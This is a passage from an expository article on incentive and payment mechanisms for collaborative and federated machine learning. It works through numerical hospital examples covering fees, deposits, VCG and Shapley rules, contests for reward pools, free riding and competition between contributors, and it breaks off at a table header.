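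If neither hospital has any money, hospital 1 gets the full model and $\lambda_2$ is one third. Hospital 2's model is worth 6, and the hospitals owe each other 1 unit, which cancels out. With a budget of 1, hospital 2 pays 1 for a model worth 7, and with a budget of 2, it pays 2 for a model worth 8. Its net reward is 6 in all three cases, so it has no reason to spend the money, while hospital 1 gains the full amount hospital 2 pays.

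The experiments show almost the same thing with five contributors. Nguyen and colleagues divided images of handwritten digits by label, giving one contributor only zeros and the others the digits 1–2, 0–3, 3–5 and 6–9. They measured value by accuracy, with one unit of money equal to 100 percentage points. With no budgets, every contributor still got a better model than its own, and the holder of 6–9 got the best one. They then gave the contributor with only zeros a budget of 0.3. Judging by the payments they report, its model improved by about 31 percentage points, barely more than the 30 it paid for. The other three contributors with weaker models used the extra income to buy better ones, gaining roughly 6, 9 and 13 points. The holder of 6–9 ended up with the whole 0.3.

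Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a larger budget benefits both the contributor who has it and the others. That contributor clearly gets a better model, but it is much less clear that the contributor is better off after payments. The experiments also kept the contributors' data fixed, so they could not show whether the payments would attract contributors or bring in more data.

Whether a contributor gains by taking part depends heavily on the exchange rate. If hospital 2 values better predictions at only half the official rate, the improvement from 5 to 8 is worth 1.5 to it, so the fee of 2 leaves it worse off than if it had stayed out. It would have done better to claim that it had no budget. *Fair Multi-party Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether anyone knows how to set such a rate, and cites surveys in which people felt that data and money are not exchangeable.

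A later scheme, from Hu, Xu and colleagues' *Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs* (2026), gives the payer better terms. Contributors share their models' predictions on public data, and a host combines them into a weighted average. A contributor with an average weight of $\phi_i$ that pays $p$ receives extra predictions worth $p/(1-\phi_i)$, and the others divide the payment in proportion to their weights. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a payment of 0.08 by the smallest contributor buys it predictions worth 0.10, and the others receive 0.05 and 0.03. Payers therefore receive more than they pay, although the discount is largest for those who already contribute most.

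### Prices announced before training

Fees can also affect who trains the model. In *A Framework for Incentivized Collaborative Learning* (Wang, Khan and colleagues, 2023), a coordinator announces a pricing plan, and each candidate joins if it expects the improvement in its model to be worth more than the price. The coordinator then picks some participants to do the training. Every participant receives the trained model and pays according to its quality.

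In their federated learning tests, a participant that did not train paid a base price $\theta z$, where $z$ is the quality of the joint model. One that did train paid

$$\theta z\,\gamma\,\sigma(z-z_j-t).$$

Here $z_j$ is the quality of its own model, and $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 as the gap between the two models passes a threshold $t$. A participant therefore pays almost nothing if it keeps up with the group and up to $\gamma$ times the base price if it falls far behind.

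Wang and colleagues tried values of $\gamma$ from 11 to 2,001 with 100 simulated participants, some of which sabotaged the training. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, ordinary federated averaging reached 50.1% accuracy when 30% of participants sent random parameters. Pricing raised accuracy to 67.0% with $\gamma=101$ but lowered it to 42.0% with $\gamma=11$. When the saboteurs mislabelled images instead, pricing made little difference, and on a data set of clothing images the harshest pricing plan did very slightly worse than no pricing. The simulated saboteurs stayed away whenever the price exceeded what they expected to gain from the model, but real ones might pay it anyway.

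A weak contributor could try to avoid the penalty by admitting that its data is poor, so that the coordinator does not pick it for training. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues select some participants at random. If the improvement is worth 3 to a free-rider and it has a 10% chance of being selected, a penalty of at least 30 makes joining unprofitable. But the same penalty would deter an honest clinic with few records, unless the coordinator sets the threshold $t$ high enough to spare the clinic.

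The coordinator does not have to keep any money. In another version, one participant trains the model and each of the others pays it a fraction $c$ of the model's value. Suppose there are three participants, whose models would be worth 10, 8 and 8. If $c$ is too high, the weaker ones would rather do the training and collect the fees themselves. Everyone agrees on the best trainer only if

$$10(1-c)\ge 8(1+2c),$$

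so $c$ can be at most $1/13$, or about 0.77 from each. If one rival's model improves to 9, the limit falls to $1/28$. A stronger rival here lowers the bill, because it gives the others an alternative.

*Incentivizing Data Collaboration* (2025) studies a platform that wants both accurate estimates and revenue. Contributors know the quality of their own data, but the platform does not. The paper proves that the best truthful mechanism sets a quality threshold and a price for each contributor. A contributor whose reported quality is above its threshold receives the model, and pays more if the others' data is more relevant to its task. A contributor below its threshold gets nothing, however much it would be willing to pay. Contributors also have more reason to improve their data when others improve theirs.

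| Scheme | Why others' value can raise a contributor's bill | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | The others supplied more of the contributor's model | The others |
| Wang and colleagues' federated plan | The base price rises, and the contributor falls further behind the group | The coordinator |
| *Incentivizing Data Collaboration* | The others' data makes the model more useful to it | The platform |

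How much a contributor gains after paying depends on which of these reasons applies. Under Nguyen and colleagues' rule, the contributor's model improves by at least as much as its bill rises, unless the data overlap. A penalty for lagging behind can exceed the improvement because it is meant to keep some candidates out. When a platform charges for relevance, the contributor is buying a better product, and how much of the benefit it keeps depends on how hard the platform pursues revenue.

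### Flat fees, reported values and deposits

A flat entry fee is easy to administer but may exclude contributors with better data. Suppose hospital 1 gains 1 from the full model and hospital 2 gains 3. If entry costs 2, hospital 2 joins but hospital 1, which has the better data, does not. Once a contributor has paid, a flat fee gives it no reason to submit better or worse data.

A fee that depends on what a contributor reports can be fairer, but it gives the contributor a reason to lie. If the fee is half the difference in standalone values and the hospitals report those values themselves, hospital 2 can claim a value of 7 and pay nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest checking claims on shared test data, or on test data that each participant gives to a third party before training. *Incentivizing Truthful Submissions in a Data Marketplace for Mean Estimation* (Chen, Clinton and Kandasamy, 2026)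 instead adjusts prices according to discrepancies between the contributors' data.

Deposits can remove some of the risk of joining. In *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019) ask each contributor to pay in advance for the improvement a perfect model would bring, then refund the part the actual model does not deliver. If a perfect model is worth 10, hospitals 1 and 2 deposit 3 and 5. If the actual model is worth 8, each gets 2 back. The remaining 4 is divided between the hospitals in proportion to their Shapley values, which are calculated from the joint model's value plus the improvement it brings each member. The shares are 7/12 and 5/12, so hospital 2 pays a net amount of about 1.33.

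A contributor whose model does not improve gets its whole deposit back, so an overoptimistic forecast costs it little. Deposits also discourage a contributor from joining under several names, because it must pay a deposit for each name.

However, deposits do not prevent contributors from lying about their task. A hospital could submit test patients on whom its own model already does well, which would make the measured improvement, and therefore the charge, small. Ohrimenko and colleagues address this by training each contributor's model to do well on the task that contributor submitted and badly on everyone else's. In their 2019 tests on handwritten digits, such models were of little use for digits outside the submitted task. The method protects the market only against misstatements that resemble another contributor's task.

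### What a mechanism cannot guarantee all at once

In general, no payment rule can simultaneously avoid outside money, leave nobody worse off, bring about every exchange of data that is worth its cost, and make truthful reporting the best strategy. Suppose that sharing its records would cost hospital 1 a net 1 unit in staff time and legal work, and that hospital 2 would gain 3. Each hospital knows only its own number. If a mediator sets the price halfway between the two reports, truthful reports give a price of 2, but hospital 2 can report a gain of 2 and pay 1.5. Hospital 1 has a similar incentive to overstate its cost, and if both misreport by enough, the mediator will conclude that sharing is not worthwhile.

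The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism removes the incentive to misreport by basing each party's payment only on what the others report. Hospital 2 pays 1, which is hospital 1's cost, and hospital 1 receives 3, which is hospital 2's gain. Neither can improve its price by lying, but the mediator pays out 2 more than it collects, which equals the entire net gain from the exchange.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no rule can avoid this problem for one buyer and one seller. Their theorem assumes that each party's valuation is private and independent of the other's, and that the two valuations come from continuous, overlapping ranges. If the ranges don't overlap, a fixed price can meet all four goals. For example, a price of 2 does so if everyone knows that hospital 2 gains at least 2.5 and that sharing costs hospital 1 at most 1.5.

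*Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) studies contributors to a shared model who each want it to reach their own quality threshold. A planner can make honesty optimal in this setting by reimbursing each contributor's costs, plus or minus a constant. No budget-balanced mechanism can do the same, because constants fixed in advance cannot match whatever the costs turn out to be. For contributors who collect data to estimate an average, Chen and colleagues prove that no non-trivial mechanism makes honesty best regardless of what the others do. Their own mechanism makes honesty best only if the others are honest too.

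Without payments, a collaboration can lose nearly all its contributors. *Unravelling in Collaborative Learning* (Capitaine, Boursier and colleagues, 2024) studies contributors who know the quality of their own data when the mediator does not. If the mediator accepts the quality they report and applies the plan that would be best under full information, contributors with good data leave, the average quality falls, and more leave, until at most one contributor remains, the one with the worst data. The paper shows that VCG payments restore the best outcome, provided someone can cover a possible deficit. Statistical checks on the data can make full participation an equilibrium with high probability without any payments.

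*Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (Alkarmi, Chen and Liu, 2026) compares two rules that balance the budget and still give up very little. One pays each contributor the difference between a Shapley value and the value of its model, which is Nguyen and colleagues' formula when everyone has the same task. This rule rewards reciprocity but does not lead to the best total outcome, even when every contributor supplies data and none is at its limit.

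It can also leave a contributor worse off when tasks differ. Suppose hospital 1's records alone are worth 7 to either hospital, while hospital 2's are worth 5 to itself and nothing to hospital 1. With both sets of records, hospital 2 gets a model worth 8 and hospital 1 still gets one worth 7. The total value to both hospitals is therefore 14 from hospital 1's records alone, 5 from hospital 2's alone and 15 from both sets together. Hospital 2's Shapley value is $\tfrac12(5+1)=3$, so it pays 5 for its model worth 8. That leaves it with 3, less than the 5 it would have had alone. Alkarmi and colleagues note that an upfront payment, here 2, could persuade it to join.

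The other rule reimburses each contributor's costs and charges a tax on the pooled data. The tax price per record equals the value of one more record. Model quality in their analysis is $1-\xi^{-\beta}$, where $\xi$ is one plus the amount of useful data and $\beta$ sets how quickly returns diminish. The tax is

$$\beta\,\xi^{-\beta-1}(\xi-1).$$

With $\beta=1$, a contributor that draws on 1 unit of useful data gets a quality of 0.5 and pays a tax of 0.25. With 4 units, the quality rises to 0.8 and the tax falls to 0.16. An extra record is worth little when data is plentiful, so a contributor can pay less in equilibria where others supply more data.

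This rule gives the best total outcome, needs no outside money and leaves nobody worse off. The proof requires that no data is harmful, that each contributor's data helps at least three contributors, and that everyone contributes more than nothing but less than its maximum. The rule does not contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite, because it guarantees only a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing its message while the others keep theirs. Contributors need to know a good deal about one another to find that equilibrium, or learn it through repeated rounds. Alkarmi and colleagues also find that benefits no longer match contributions when contributors differ.

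*Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning* (2026) describes another budget-balanced rule, which lets its designer choose how much weight a measure of welfare gives to the worst-off contributors. Any equilibrium in which everyone contributes maximises that measure.

### Poor contributors with valuable data

The most serious practical objection to fees is that they may exclude contributors who cannot pay, however valuable their data is. For example, a clinic with a few rare-disease patients might have a model worth 1, while a large hospital has one worth 7, and together they could train one worth 14. The clinic's records would double the value of the hospital's model, but with only two contributors, the fee depends only on what each one's own model is worth. The clinic would owe 3 if they split the total gain equally, and 6 under Nguyen and colleagues' rule. A deposit would make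 this worse, because the contributor with the weakest model must deposit the most.

Excluding contributors may also harm other people. Charlson's *Digital gold?* models a data market whose operator provides a service based on what it learns from the data. The operator's estimates of people's characteristics are less accurate for minority groups and for those who demand more for their data, so these groups get a worse service.

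Nguyen and colleagues' budget rule partly solves this problem. With no money, the clinic still gets a model worth 8, which is far better than its own but well short of the full model. If a public funder paid the clinic's fee of 6, the clinic would get the model worth 14 and the hospital would get 6 in cash. Such subsidies may only need to be temporary. In *Federated Learning as a Network Effects Game* (2023), a federation that is too small collapses, and one that passes a tipping point grows by itself. The server pays newcomers only to get past each tipping point and stops paying at the largest stable size. Temporary payments work if a larger group makes joining more attractive, but they would not help a clinic that is still poor after everyone has joined.

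Deferred payment suits a contributor that will save money by using the model. If the clinic expects savings worth 13 over several years, it can pay 6 out of them and keep the other 7. Someone has to bear the risk that the savings never arrive or that the clinic doesn't pay. The mediator cannot repossess a model that the clinic has copied, so until the clinic has paid, the mediator might keep the model on its own servers and let the clinic send queries to it.

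If the model has paying customers, the mediator can subtract the fee from the clinic's share of the revenue pool, so the clinic needs no cash. Even then, the clinic could go unpaid. Joseph, Song and Ray Chaudhury (2026), in *Fair Revenue Distribution in Data Markets*, point out that when several sellers have equally valuable, interchangeable data, an operator that maximises revenue may use only one seller's data and pay the others nothing. They propose a guaranteed minimum payment for each seller. Finding the best allocation under such guarantees is computationally hard, and their faster method may deliver only a fraction of both the minimum payments and the best possible revenue.

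Contributors can avoid payments by bartering data. Under the contract in *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* (2026), each pair of contributors exchanges equal numbers of records, set by whichever has collected fewer. A clinic with 60 records would get 60 from each partner that has at least that many, however rare its own patients are.

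## How much data contributors collect and whom they want to join

Most of the examples so far assume each contributor's records are fixed. But a hospital that knows how the mediator will pay can decide how many patients to enrol and how much to spend on cleaning their records. It may also influence who else joins.

### A contest for a fixed pool

Suppose $n$ contributors divide a fixed pool $B$ in proportion to the data they collect, and each unit of data costs $c$. A contributor that collects $x_i$ out of a total of $X$ keeps

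$$B\,\frac{x_i}{X}-c\,x_i.$$

The economist Gordon Tullock studied this contest in his work on lobbying, where rivals spend money to win a prize and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Here each contributor gets that share of the pool instead of a chance to win all of it.

An extra unit of data earns $B(X-x_i)/X^2$, and a contributor keeps collecting until this falls to $c$. If the contributors are all alike, each collects

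$$x=\frac{B(n-1)}{n^2c}.$$

With a pool of 100 and a unit cost of 1, the results are:

| Contributors | Each collects | Total collected | Each keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

The contributors as a group gain nothing from this spending, because the pool is 100 however much they collect. If two of them agreed to collect 1 unit each, each would keep 49 instead of 25. But each would have a reason to break the agreement, since one that secretly collected 9 units would get 90% of the pool and keep 81. The mediator does benefit from the spending, because it pays 100 in every case and gets the most data from ten contributors.

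Contributors with very different costs compete less. If one pays 1 per unit of data and the other pays 3, they collect 18.75 and 6.25 units, half the total that two contributors paying 1 would collect. After collection costs, the first keeps about 56 and the second about 6.

A rival's data can lead a contributor to collect more or less. With the same pool and a unit cost of 1, the best reply to a rival that collects $y$ units is to collect $10\sqrt{y}-y$. That is 16 units when the rival collects 4, 25 when it collects 25, 16 when it collects 64, and none when it collects 100. *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning* models contributors as adjusting their contributions round by round until nobody gains from a further change. In this contest, they would reach that point quickly. If one starts with 4 units, the other replies with 16, the first with 24, and the second with almost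 exactly 25.

### Too much data or too little

Now suppose that more data brings in more revenue, so that the pool is $20\sqrt{X}$. There are two contributors, and a unit of data costs 1. Their joint surplus, the pool minus the cost of collection, is highest when they collect 100 units in total.

| How they divide the pool | Total data | Pool | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum | 100 | 200 | 100 |
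| In proportion to data | 225 | 300 | 75 |
| Equally | 25 | 100 | 75 |
| By Shapley value | 146 | 241 | 96 |

Proportional sharing leads to more than twice the best amount, and an equal split to a quarter of it. To see why, start from the joint optimum, with 50 units each. One more unit costs 1 and adds 1 to the pool. Under proportional sharing, a contributor with a share $s$ of the data earns

$$s\,P'(X)+(1-s)\,\frac{P(X)}{X}$$

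from an extra unit, a weighted average of what the unit adds to the pool and what the average unit earns. Here these are 1 and 2, so the contributor earns 1.5. The additional 0.5 comes out of the other contributor's payment, which is why collecting more is profitable for one and wasteful for the two together. Under an equal split, the contributor earns only 0.5 from the extra unit, and the other gets the remaining 0.5 for free.

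Contributors therefore collect too much data when an average unit of data earns more than an additional one. Under the same condition, a rival's extra data lowers a contributor's proportional reward. If the pool grew in proportion to the data, proportional sharing would lead contributors to collect the right amount.

The Shapley value comes closest to the optimum because it pays for average marginal contributions, which lie between the value of the first units and the value of the last. At the joint optimum, an extra unit earns about 1.21. But this advantage shrinks in larger groups. With ten contributors, Shapley sharing leads to 252 units and a surplus of about 65. Proportional sharing leads to 361 units and an equal split leads to 1, and both produce a surplus of 19.

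When contributors are alike, the mediator can correct both errors by dividing half of the pool in proportion to data and the other half equally. An extra unit then earns 1, the average of 1.5 and 0.5, and the contributors collect 100 units. If the pool grows as $X^{\varepsilon}$, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, the right fraction to divide in proportion to data is $\varepsilon$, however many contributors there are. When contributors differ, the correction is only approximate, because large contributors collect too little and small ones too much. The equally divided half also attracts newcomers with nothing to offer, so the mediator has to control who joins.

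"Too much" here means more than is best for the contributors. Patients or customers may benefit from a better model without paying for the full benefit. If the model were worth $30\sqrt{X}$ to everyone together while the pool remained $20\sqrt{X}$, the best amount of data for everyone together would be 225, which is what two contributors collect under proportional sharing.

### Holmstrom's problem with teams

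The equal split is an example of a problem that the economist Bengt Holmstrom analysed in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), in which several people produce something together and nobody can measure how much effort each one made. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, explains that pay can therefore depend only on the total output, and the shares have to add up to it. A member makes the efficient effort only if its pay rises by the full value of anything it adds. With two members, total pay would have to rise by 2 whenever output rose by 1. Baik's lecture slides give the general result that no contract leads to efficient effort if pay varies smoothly with output and always adds up to exactly the output.

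Holmstrom's solution is to pay out less than the whole output when it falls short of a target. In the data example, the mediator could pay each contributor 100 if they jointly collect at least 100 units, and nothing otherwise. If each collects 50, each is left with 50 after the cost of collecting, and neither would gain by collecting less. Baik points out that this gives a team a reason to have an owner, who keeps the forfeited money. But a mediator in that role would profit if the contributors just missed the target, so the contributors might not trust it to measure the data. And if one contributor collects nothing, the other gains nothing by reaching the target alone, so both may collect nothing.

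The threat of losing everything also suits only contributors who can bear risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, notes that Holmstrom's solution does not generally work for people who dislike risk. He proposes a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low. Among contracts that pay out exactly the output, it achieves the best effort in the most cases.

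Data is often easier to measure than effort. The half-and-half rule can pay out the whole pool and still lead to the best amount of data only because the mediator can count each contributor's units. *How to share it out* (2017) gets a similar result with less information. Its rule uses a contest-like ranking of the members' efforts, always pays out the entire output, and leads to efficient effort if the mediator knows something about the ranking, such as its precision.

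This suggests a narrower case for relative rewards. In the working-paper version of *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1981) concludes that comparing people is useful only for the information it provides: "Competition per se is worthless." If a mild winter leaves every hospital with few influenza patients, the mediator can compare hospitals to see which ones still tried to find them. But if the mediator can already count the records and check their quality, it learns nothing new by making hospitals compete for a pool.

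### Free riding when the reward is a model

Contributors who receive a model instead of money can free ride too. Suppose two hospitals each value a model trained on $m$ records at $20\sqrt{m}$, and each record costs 1 to collect. Alone, a hospital collects 100 records and has a model worth 200. If the two share everything, each is willing to add records only until the total reaches 100, so together they collect only as many records as one would have collected alone.

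When contributors' costs differ, only the one with the lowest costs therefore collects any data, which is the result mentioned earlier from *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, by Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan. If a problem is too expensive for any contributor to tackle alone, nobody collects anything, even when a joint effort would be worthwhile.

One solution, accuracy shaping, makes the quality of each contributor's model depend on how much data it collects. Up to the amount it would have collected alone, a contributor gets a model trained only on its own data. Beyond that point, each extra record improves its model by slightly more than the record costs to collect, until the model is as good as the full model. Every contributor therefore keeps collecting until then, and the mediator never has to hand out a weaker model.

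The following table applies this rule to the two hospitals. (The one-for-one exchange is the barter contract from *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*.)

| Arrangement | Total records | Value of each model | Combined surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Free sharing | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Accuracy shaping | 1,166 | 683 | 200 |
| One-for-one exchange, at its best | 400 | 400 | 400 |

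Under accuracy shaping, the hospitals collect almost three times as much data as is best for them and end up with the same surplus as if they had never collaborated. They are better off under free sharing, despite the free riding. Karimireddy and colleagues prove more generally that each contributor's surplus under accuracy shaping is the same as it would be alone, because the rule is designed to collect as much data as possible, and collecting it uses up the whole gain from collaboration. In the accuracy formula they analyse, each member of a very large group collects three times as much as it would alone.

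They defend this on the grounds that it benefits the people who use the model. Their main example is a government that requires self-driving car companies to share data, where better models could prevent accidents. The argument is reasonable in that case, but companies would have no reason to join voluntarily, since they gain almost nothing. The rule also assumes that every record is equally useful and that the mediator can verify contributors' costs. If it cannot, it has to let contributors keep some of the gain so that they report their costs truthfully.

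The one-for-one exchange does better in this example because each record a hospital collects also brings it one of its partner's, up to the number the partner has collected. When both hospitals have collected 200, each has access to 400, and a record is worth 0.5. A hospital that collects one fewer saves 1 but loses two records worth 0.5 each, its own and one of its partner's, so it gains nothing. If it collects one more, it gets no extra record in return, and the new record costs 1 but is worth only 0.5.

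However, the hospitals could also settle at any equal amount from 50 to 200 records each. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* proves that the highest of these stable outcomes is the best for everyone, and that no other outcome would benefit one contributor without harming another. It also shows that a mediator can find this outcome by identifying which contributor would stop collecting soonest even if all the others kept up, fixing that contributor's amount, and repeating this for the rest. If the mediator can enforce the recommended amounts, no contributor gains by misreporting its costs and benefits when the others report honestly. If the mediator can't enforce them, a contributor can understate how much it wants to collect so that the others collect more, and then match them.

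In this scheme, one contributor's effort encourages another's, in the sense that an increase in the total data one can use never reduces the total the other can use. The number of records a contributor collects can still fall. For example, a hospital that wants ten records collects all ten if its partner has none, but only five if its partner has five to exchange.

In the highest-effort equilibrium of the mechanism with thresholds and prices in *Incentivizing Data Collaboration*, each contributor also works harder on its data when the others' data is more relevant to its task. By contrast, a strong rival in a contest for a fixed pool eventually makes a contributor give up.

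Competition can also help produce the right mix of data. In *Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning*, Huang, Karimireddy and Jordan (2023) penalise contributors who supply less than the others relative to their share of the best mix. If 40% of the records in the best data set would come from one hospital, that hospital has a reason to supply at least two thirds as many records as everyone else combined. The penalty fixes the proportions but not the total amount of data.

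### Which newcomers existing members would admit

In the contest for a fixed pool of 100, adding a third contributor raises the total data from 50 to 67 but cuts what each existing member keeps from 25 to 11. The mediator would therefore welcome a third contributor, but the existing members would not. When revenue can grow, whether the members want a newcomer depends on what the newcomer contributes.

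Suppose A and B have different data worth 30 and 20, and the mediator divides revenue by Shapley value. C wants to join. Its data may duplicate B's exactly, it may be worth 20 with half of it duplicating B's, or it may be useless alone but add 30 when combined with A's, as follow-up results for A's patients might. The table compares the case where revenue equals the total value of the data with the case where revenue is fixed at 50.

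| C's data | Growing revenue: A, B, C | Fixed revenue: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| C stays out | 30, 20, – | 30, 20, – |
| Duplicates B's | 30, 10, 10 | 30, 10, 10 |
| Half new | 30, 15, 15 | 25, 12.5, 12.5 |
| Complements A's | 45, 20, 15 | 28.1, 12.5, 9.4 |

With growing revenue, A gains from a complementary newcomer and B loses nothing. The half-new data is the awkward case, because it adds 10 to revenue but costs B 5. If B has a veto, it will keep out a contributor who would have made the group as a whole better off. With fixed revenue, even A loses when C brings data that makes A's more valuable. (Members who sell competing products may have further reasons to exclude a newcomer.)

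One way to persuade B is to pay C only for the value it adds. C would then get 10 for the half-new data, and the existing members could keep their 50. C would join only if its costs were below 10, which is also when its data is worth having. The drawback is that C gets nothing for the duplicated half, while B gets full credit for the same records because it joined first.

A mediator can instead promise members that their rewards will never fall when someone joins. Chen, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Time-Aware Fairness in Data Sharing*, object that such a scheme by Ge and colleagues can be unfair to later contributors. If the first contributor raises a model's accuracy from 0 to 0.8, it keeps the credit for that improvement even if a later contributor with better data raises accuracy to 0.99. Yet almost anyone's data might have achieved the first improvement. The scheme also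 works only when a group's value depends on its size alone, so it cannot address most questions about whose data is better.

A newcomer may even harm a contributor with whom it shares nothing. *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms* considers contributors who may exchange data only with certain partners, for legal or competitive reasons. If hospital 2 exchanges data with both hospital 1 and a newcomer, the newcomer's records may satisfy hospital 2's needs. Hospital 2 then collects fewer records of its own, leaving fewer for hospital 1 to receive. Without such restrictions, this problem does not arise, and one contributor having more data never hurts the others.

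The opposite problem arises when everyone wants a contributor whom the mediator cannot attract with a share of the pool. Anagnostides and colleagues show that if one contributor's cost can be as high as the whole budget, any fixed payment rule may attract a group worth far less than the best affordable one, and the gap can grow with the square root of the number of contributors. They propose choosing at random between their leave-one-out payments and a rule that selects a single contributor, which guarantees, on average, at least a third of the best affordable value.

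### Waiting for others to join

A contributor may also want to see who else joins before it commits. Suppose that preparing its records costs a hospital 6, and the mediator pays it 10 only if the model reaches a target accuracy. A hospital that joins when the chance of reaching the target is 50% loses 1 on average. Waiting until success is certain would gain it 4, but if every hospital waits, the model never reaches the target.

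Chen, Pham and colleagues propose better rewards for contributors who join earlier. In their setting, contributors join when they like, and the mediator closes the collaboration and hands out models once the accuracy is high enough. Some delays, such as those from obtaining patients' consent, are hard to avoid, but contributors can often shorten them if they have a reason to hurry. The scheme is for data that keeps its value, such as medical records, not data like share prices.

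The reward rules require that joining earlier never lower a contributor's reward, and that it raise the reward if the contributor's data works especially well with data from those who joined before it. Useless data earns no reward, however early it arrives. If two contributors are both essential, meaning the model would be worthless without either one, they get equal rewards regardless of when they join. A specialist hospital with irreplaceable records therefore gets no less than another essential contributor that joined earlier.

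Simply dividing Shapley values by joining time does not work, because a late contributor can get less than its data are worth alone. In an example from Chen, Pham and colleagues, two contributors' data are worth 0.2 each alone and 1 together, so both Shapley values are 0.5. If one joins four periods late and the mediator divides its score by 5, it gets only 0.1.

Their first method treats each period as a separate collaboration. A contributor's reward is the weighted average

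$$r_i=\sum_{\tau=0}^{T}w_\tau\,\phi_i(\tau),\qquad w_\tau=\frac{\beta^\tau}{1+\beta+\dots+\beta^T},$$

where $\phi_i(\tau)$ is its Shapley value among the contributors present in period $\tau$, or its standalone value if it has not yet joined. A smaller $\beta$ gives more weight to early periods. With $\beta=1$, the late contributor in the example gets 0.2 for four periods and 0.5 for the fifth, an average of 0.26.

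But the punctual contributor also gets 0.26, because it had no partner for the first four periods. With only two contributors, this method lowers both rewards equally for the delay and never compensates the one that went first for the risk it took. The second method, which discounts the extra value a group creates together according to when its last member joined, has the same result.

With three contributors, the punctual ones do receive more than the latecomer. Suppose their data are worth 0.1 each alone, 0.4 in pairs and 1 together, and one of them arrives a period late. The latecomer's reward falls from 0.333 to 0.217, and the others' rewards fall from 0.333 to 0.267 each. The punctual contributors still lose 20% of their reward, even though the mediator could give them the full model at no cost.

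The same pattern appeared in the experiments, which had three contributors. In a synthetic test, the first contributor's data was worth slightly more than the second's (10.58 against 9.43), and the third's was worth much less (5.48). All three rewards fell as the first contributor joined later. At one setting of each method, the first contributor's reward dropped below the second's when the first joined three or more periods late, but never below the third's. With Californian house values, where the differences in data value were larger, the ranking never changed. The experimenters chose the joining times themselves, so these tests show how the rewards respond to a delay but not whether real hospitals would join sooner.

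Both methods also need a measure under which separate groups' data is worth at least as much together as the sum of its separate values, a condition that overlapping data violates. Chen, Pham and colleagues therefore value a coalition by how much the full group would lose if it left. This keeps the Shapley values the same but changes the guarantee against being worse off. For the two hospitals whose data are worth 7 and 5 separately and 8 together, hospital 1's data counts as 3 instead of 7, so its guaranteed minimum reward is only 3. In practice, the mediator also trains each contributor's reward model on that contributor's own data, so the model is unlikely to be worse than one the contributor could train alone.

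### How poor data can drive out good

A group that admits everyone may lose its best members. Capitaine and colleagues found that collaborative learning can unravel in the same way as the market for used cars. Buyers who cannot judge a car's quality offer a price based on the average. Owners of good cars then refuse to sell, which lowers the average quality and the price, and more owners withdraw.

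In their model, all contributors want good predictions for the same population, but each draws its records from a slightly different one. The mismatch is the contributor's bias, $\theta_j$. A model trained on $N$ pooled records has an excess error of at most

$$2\left[\frac{\alpha}{(1+N)^{\gamma}}+\beta+\bar\theta\right]$$

with high probability, where $\bar\theta$ is the average bias of the pooled records and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ depend on the learning problem. More records reduce the first term but do nothing about the bias.

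Suppose three hospitals have biases that add 0, 4 and 8 points to their error. If they pool their data, each takes on the group's average bias, but the extra records cut the error by 3 points with three hospitals and by 1.5 with two. The average bias of all three is 4, so joining would raise the least biased hospital's error by 4 points and lower it by only 3, and it leaves. The average bias of the remaining two is 6, so the second hospital would add 2 points of error to remove 1.5, and it leaves too, which leaves only the most biased hospital.

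A mediator that knew the biases could prevent this. In Capitaine and colleagues' best plan, everyone joins and gets the model, but only those with the least biased data supply records. The mediator asks suppliers with better data for fewer records, to compensate them for the errors that others bring in. In a typical classification problem, a group eight times as large needs about four times as many suppliers.

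If the mediator relies on contributors to report the quality of their own data, the same plan gives each of them a reason to claim the highest quality so they can collect less. The mediator then cannot tell who should be allowed to collect less, and the group breaks up.

Capitaine and colleagues propose statistical checks as an alternative to payments. The mediator compares a small sample from each contributor with a few trusted records from the target population. For a yes-or-no prediction, the mediator reverses the answers in the contributor's sample, adds the trusted records, and trains a model on the mixture. No model can fit both the trusted answers and the reversed ones if the two sources agree, so if a model fits both well, the contributor's data must differ from the target, and the mediator assigns it a high bias.

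The mediator then uses these estimates to decide how many records to request. It deliberately risks requesting too few rather than too many, so that a mistake does not drive anyone away. Even if no single contributor gains by leaving, several hospitals with good data might do better by leaving together. Capitaine and colleagues leave open how to prevent this.

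## Contributors who compete in the same market

A mediator can make sure that nobody's reward falls when others contribute more, for example by giving everyone the same model and no money. But it cannot stop contributors from using that model to win each other's customers. A firm can therefore lose when a competitor gets a better model, even if the payment rule contains no relative reward. Conversely, hospitals in different countries may compete for shares of a fixed reward pool without competing for patients.

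A contributor who shares a fixed pool of rewards generally wants the others to supply little data, while a firm that receives a shared model wants its competitors to supply a lot, because their records improve its own model. Supplying its own data hurts the firm, because that data improves its competitors' models.

### When the stronger firm refuses

Suppose the two hospitals whose data are worth 7 and 5 separately and 8 together are private and compete for patients. Both receive the model worth 8, so they gain 1 and 3. If each loses a fraction $\delta$ of the other's gain, their net gains are

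$$1-3\delta\quad\text{and}\quad 3-\delta.$$

Hospital 1 refuses to collaborate when $\delta$ exceeds one third. But the two hospitals' combined gain is $4(1-\delta)$, which is positive whenever $\delta$ is below 1. So when $\delta$ is between one third and 1, hospital 1 blocks a collaboration that would make the pair better off overall.

Hospital 2 can compensate hospital 1, or the mediator can give hospital 2 a weaker model. The table compares these remedies at $\delta=0.5$.

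| Arrangement | Hospital 1's net gain | Hospital 2's net gain | Total |
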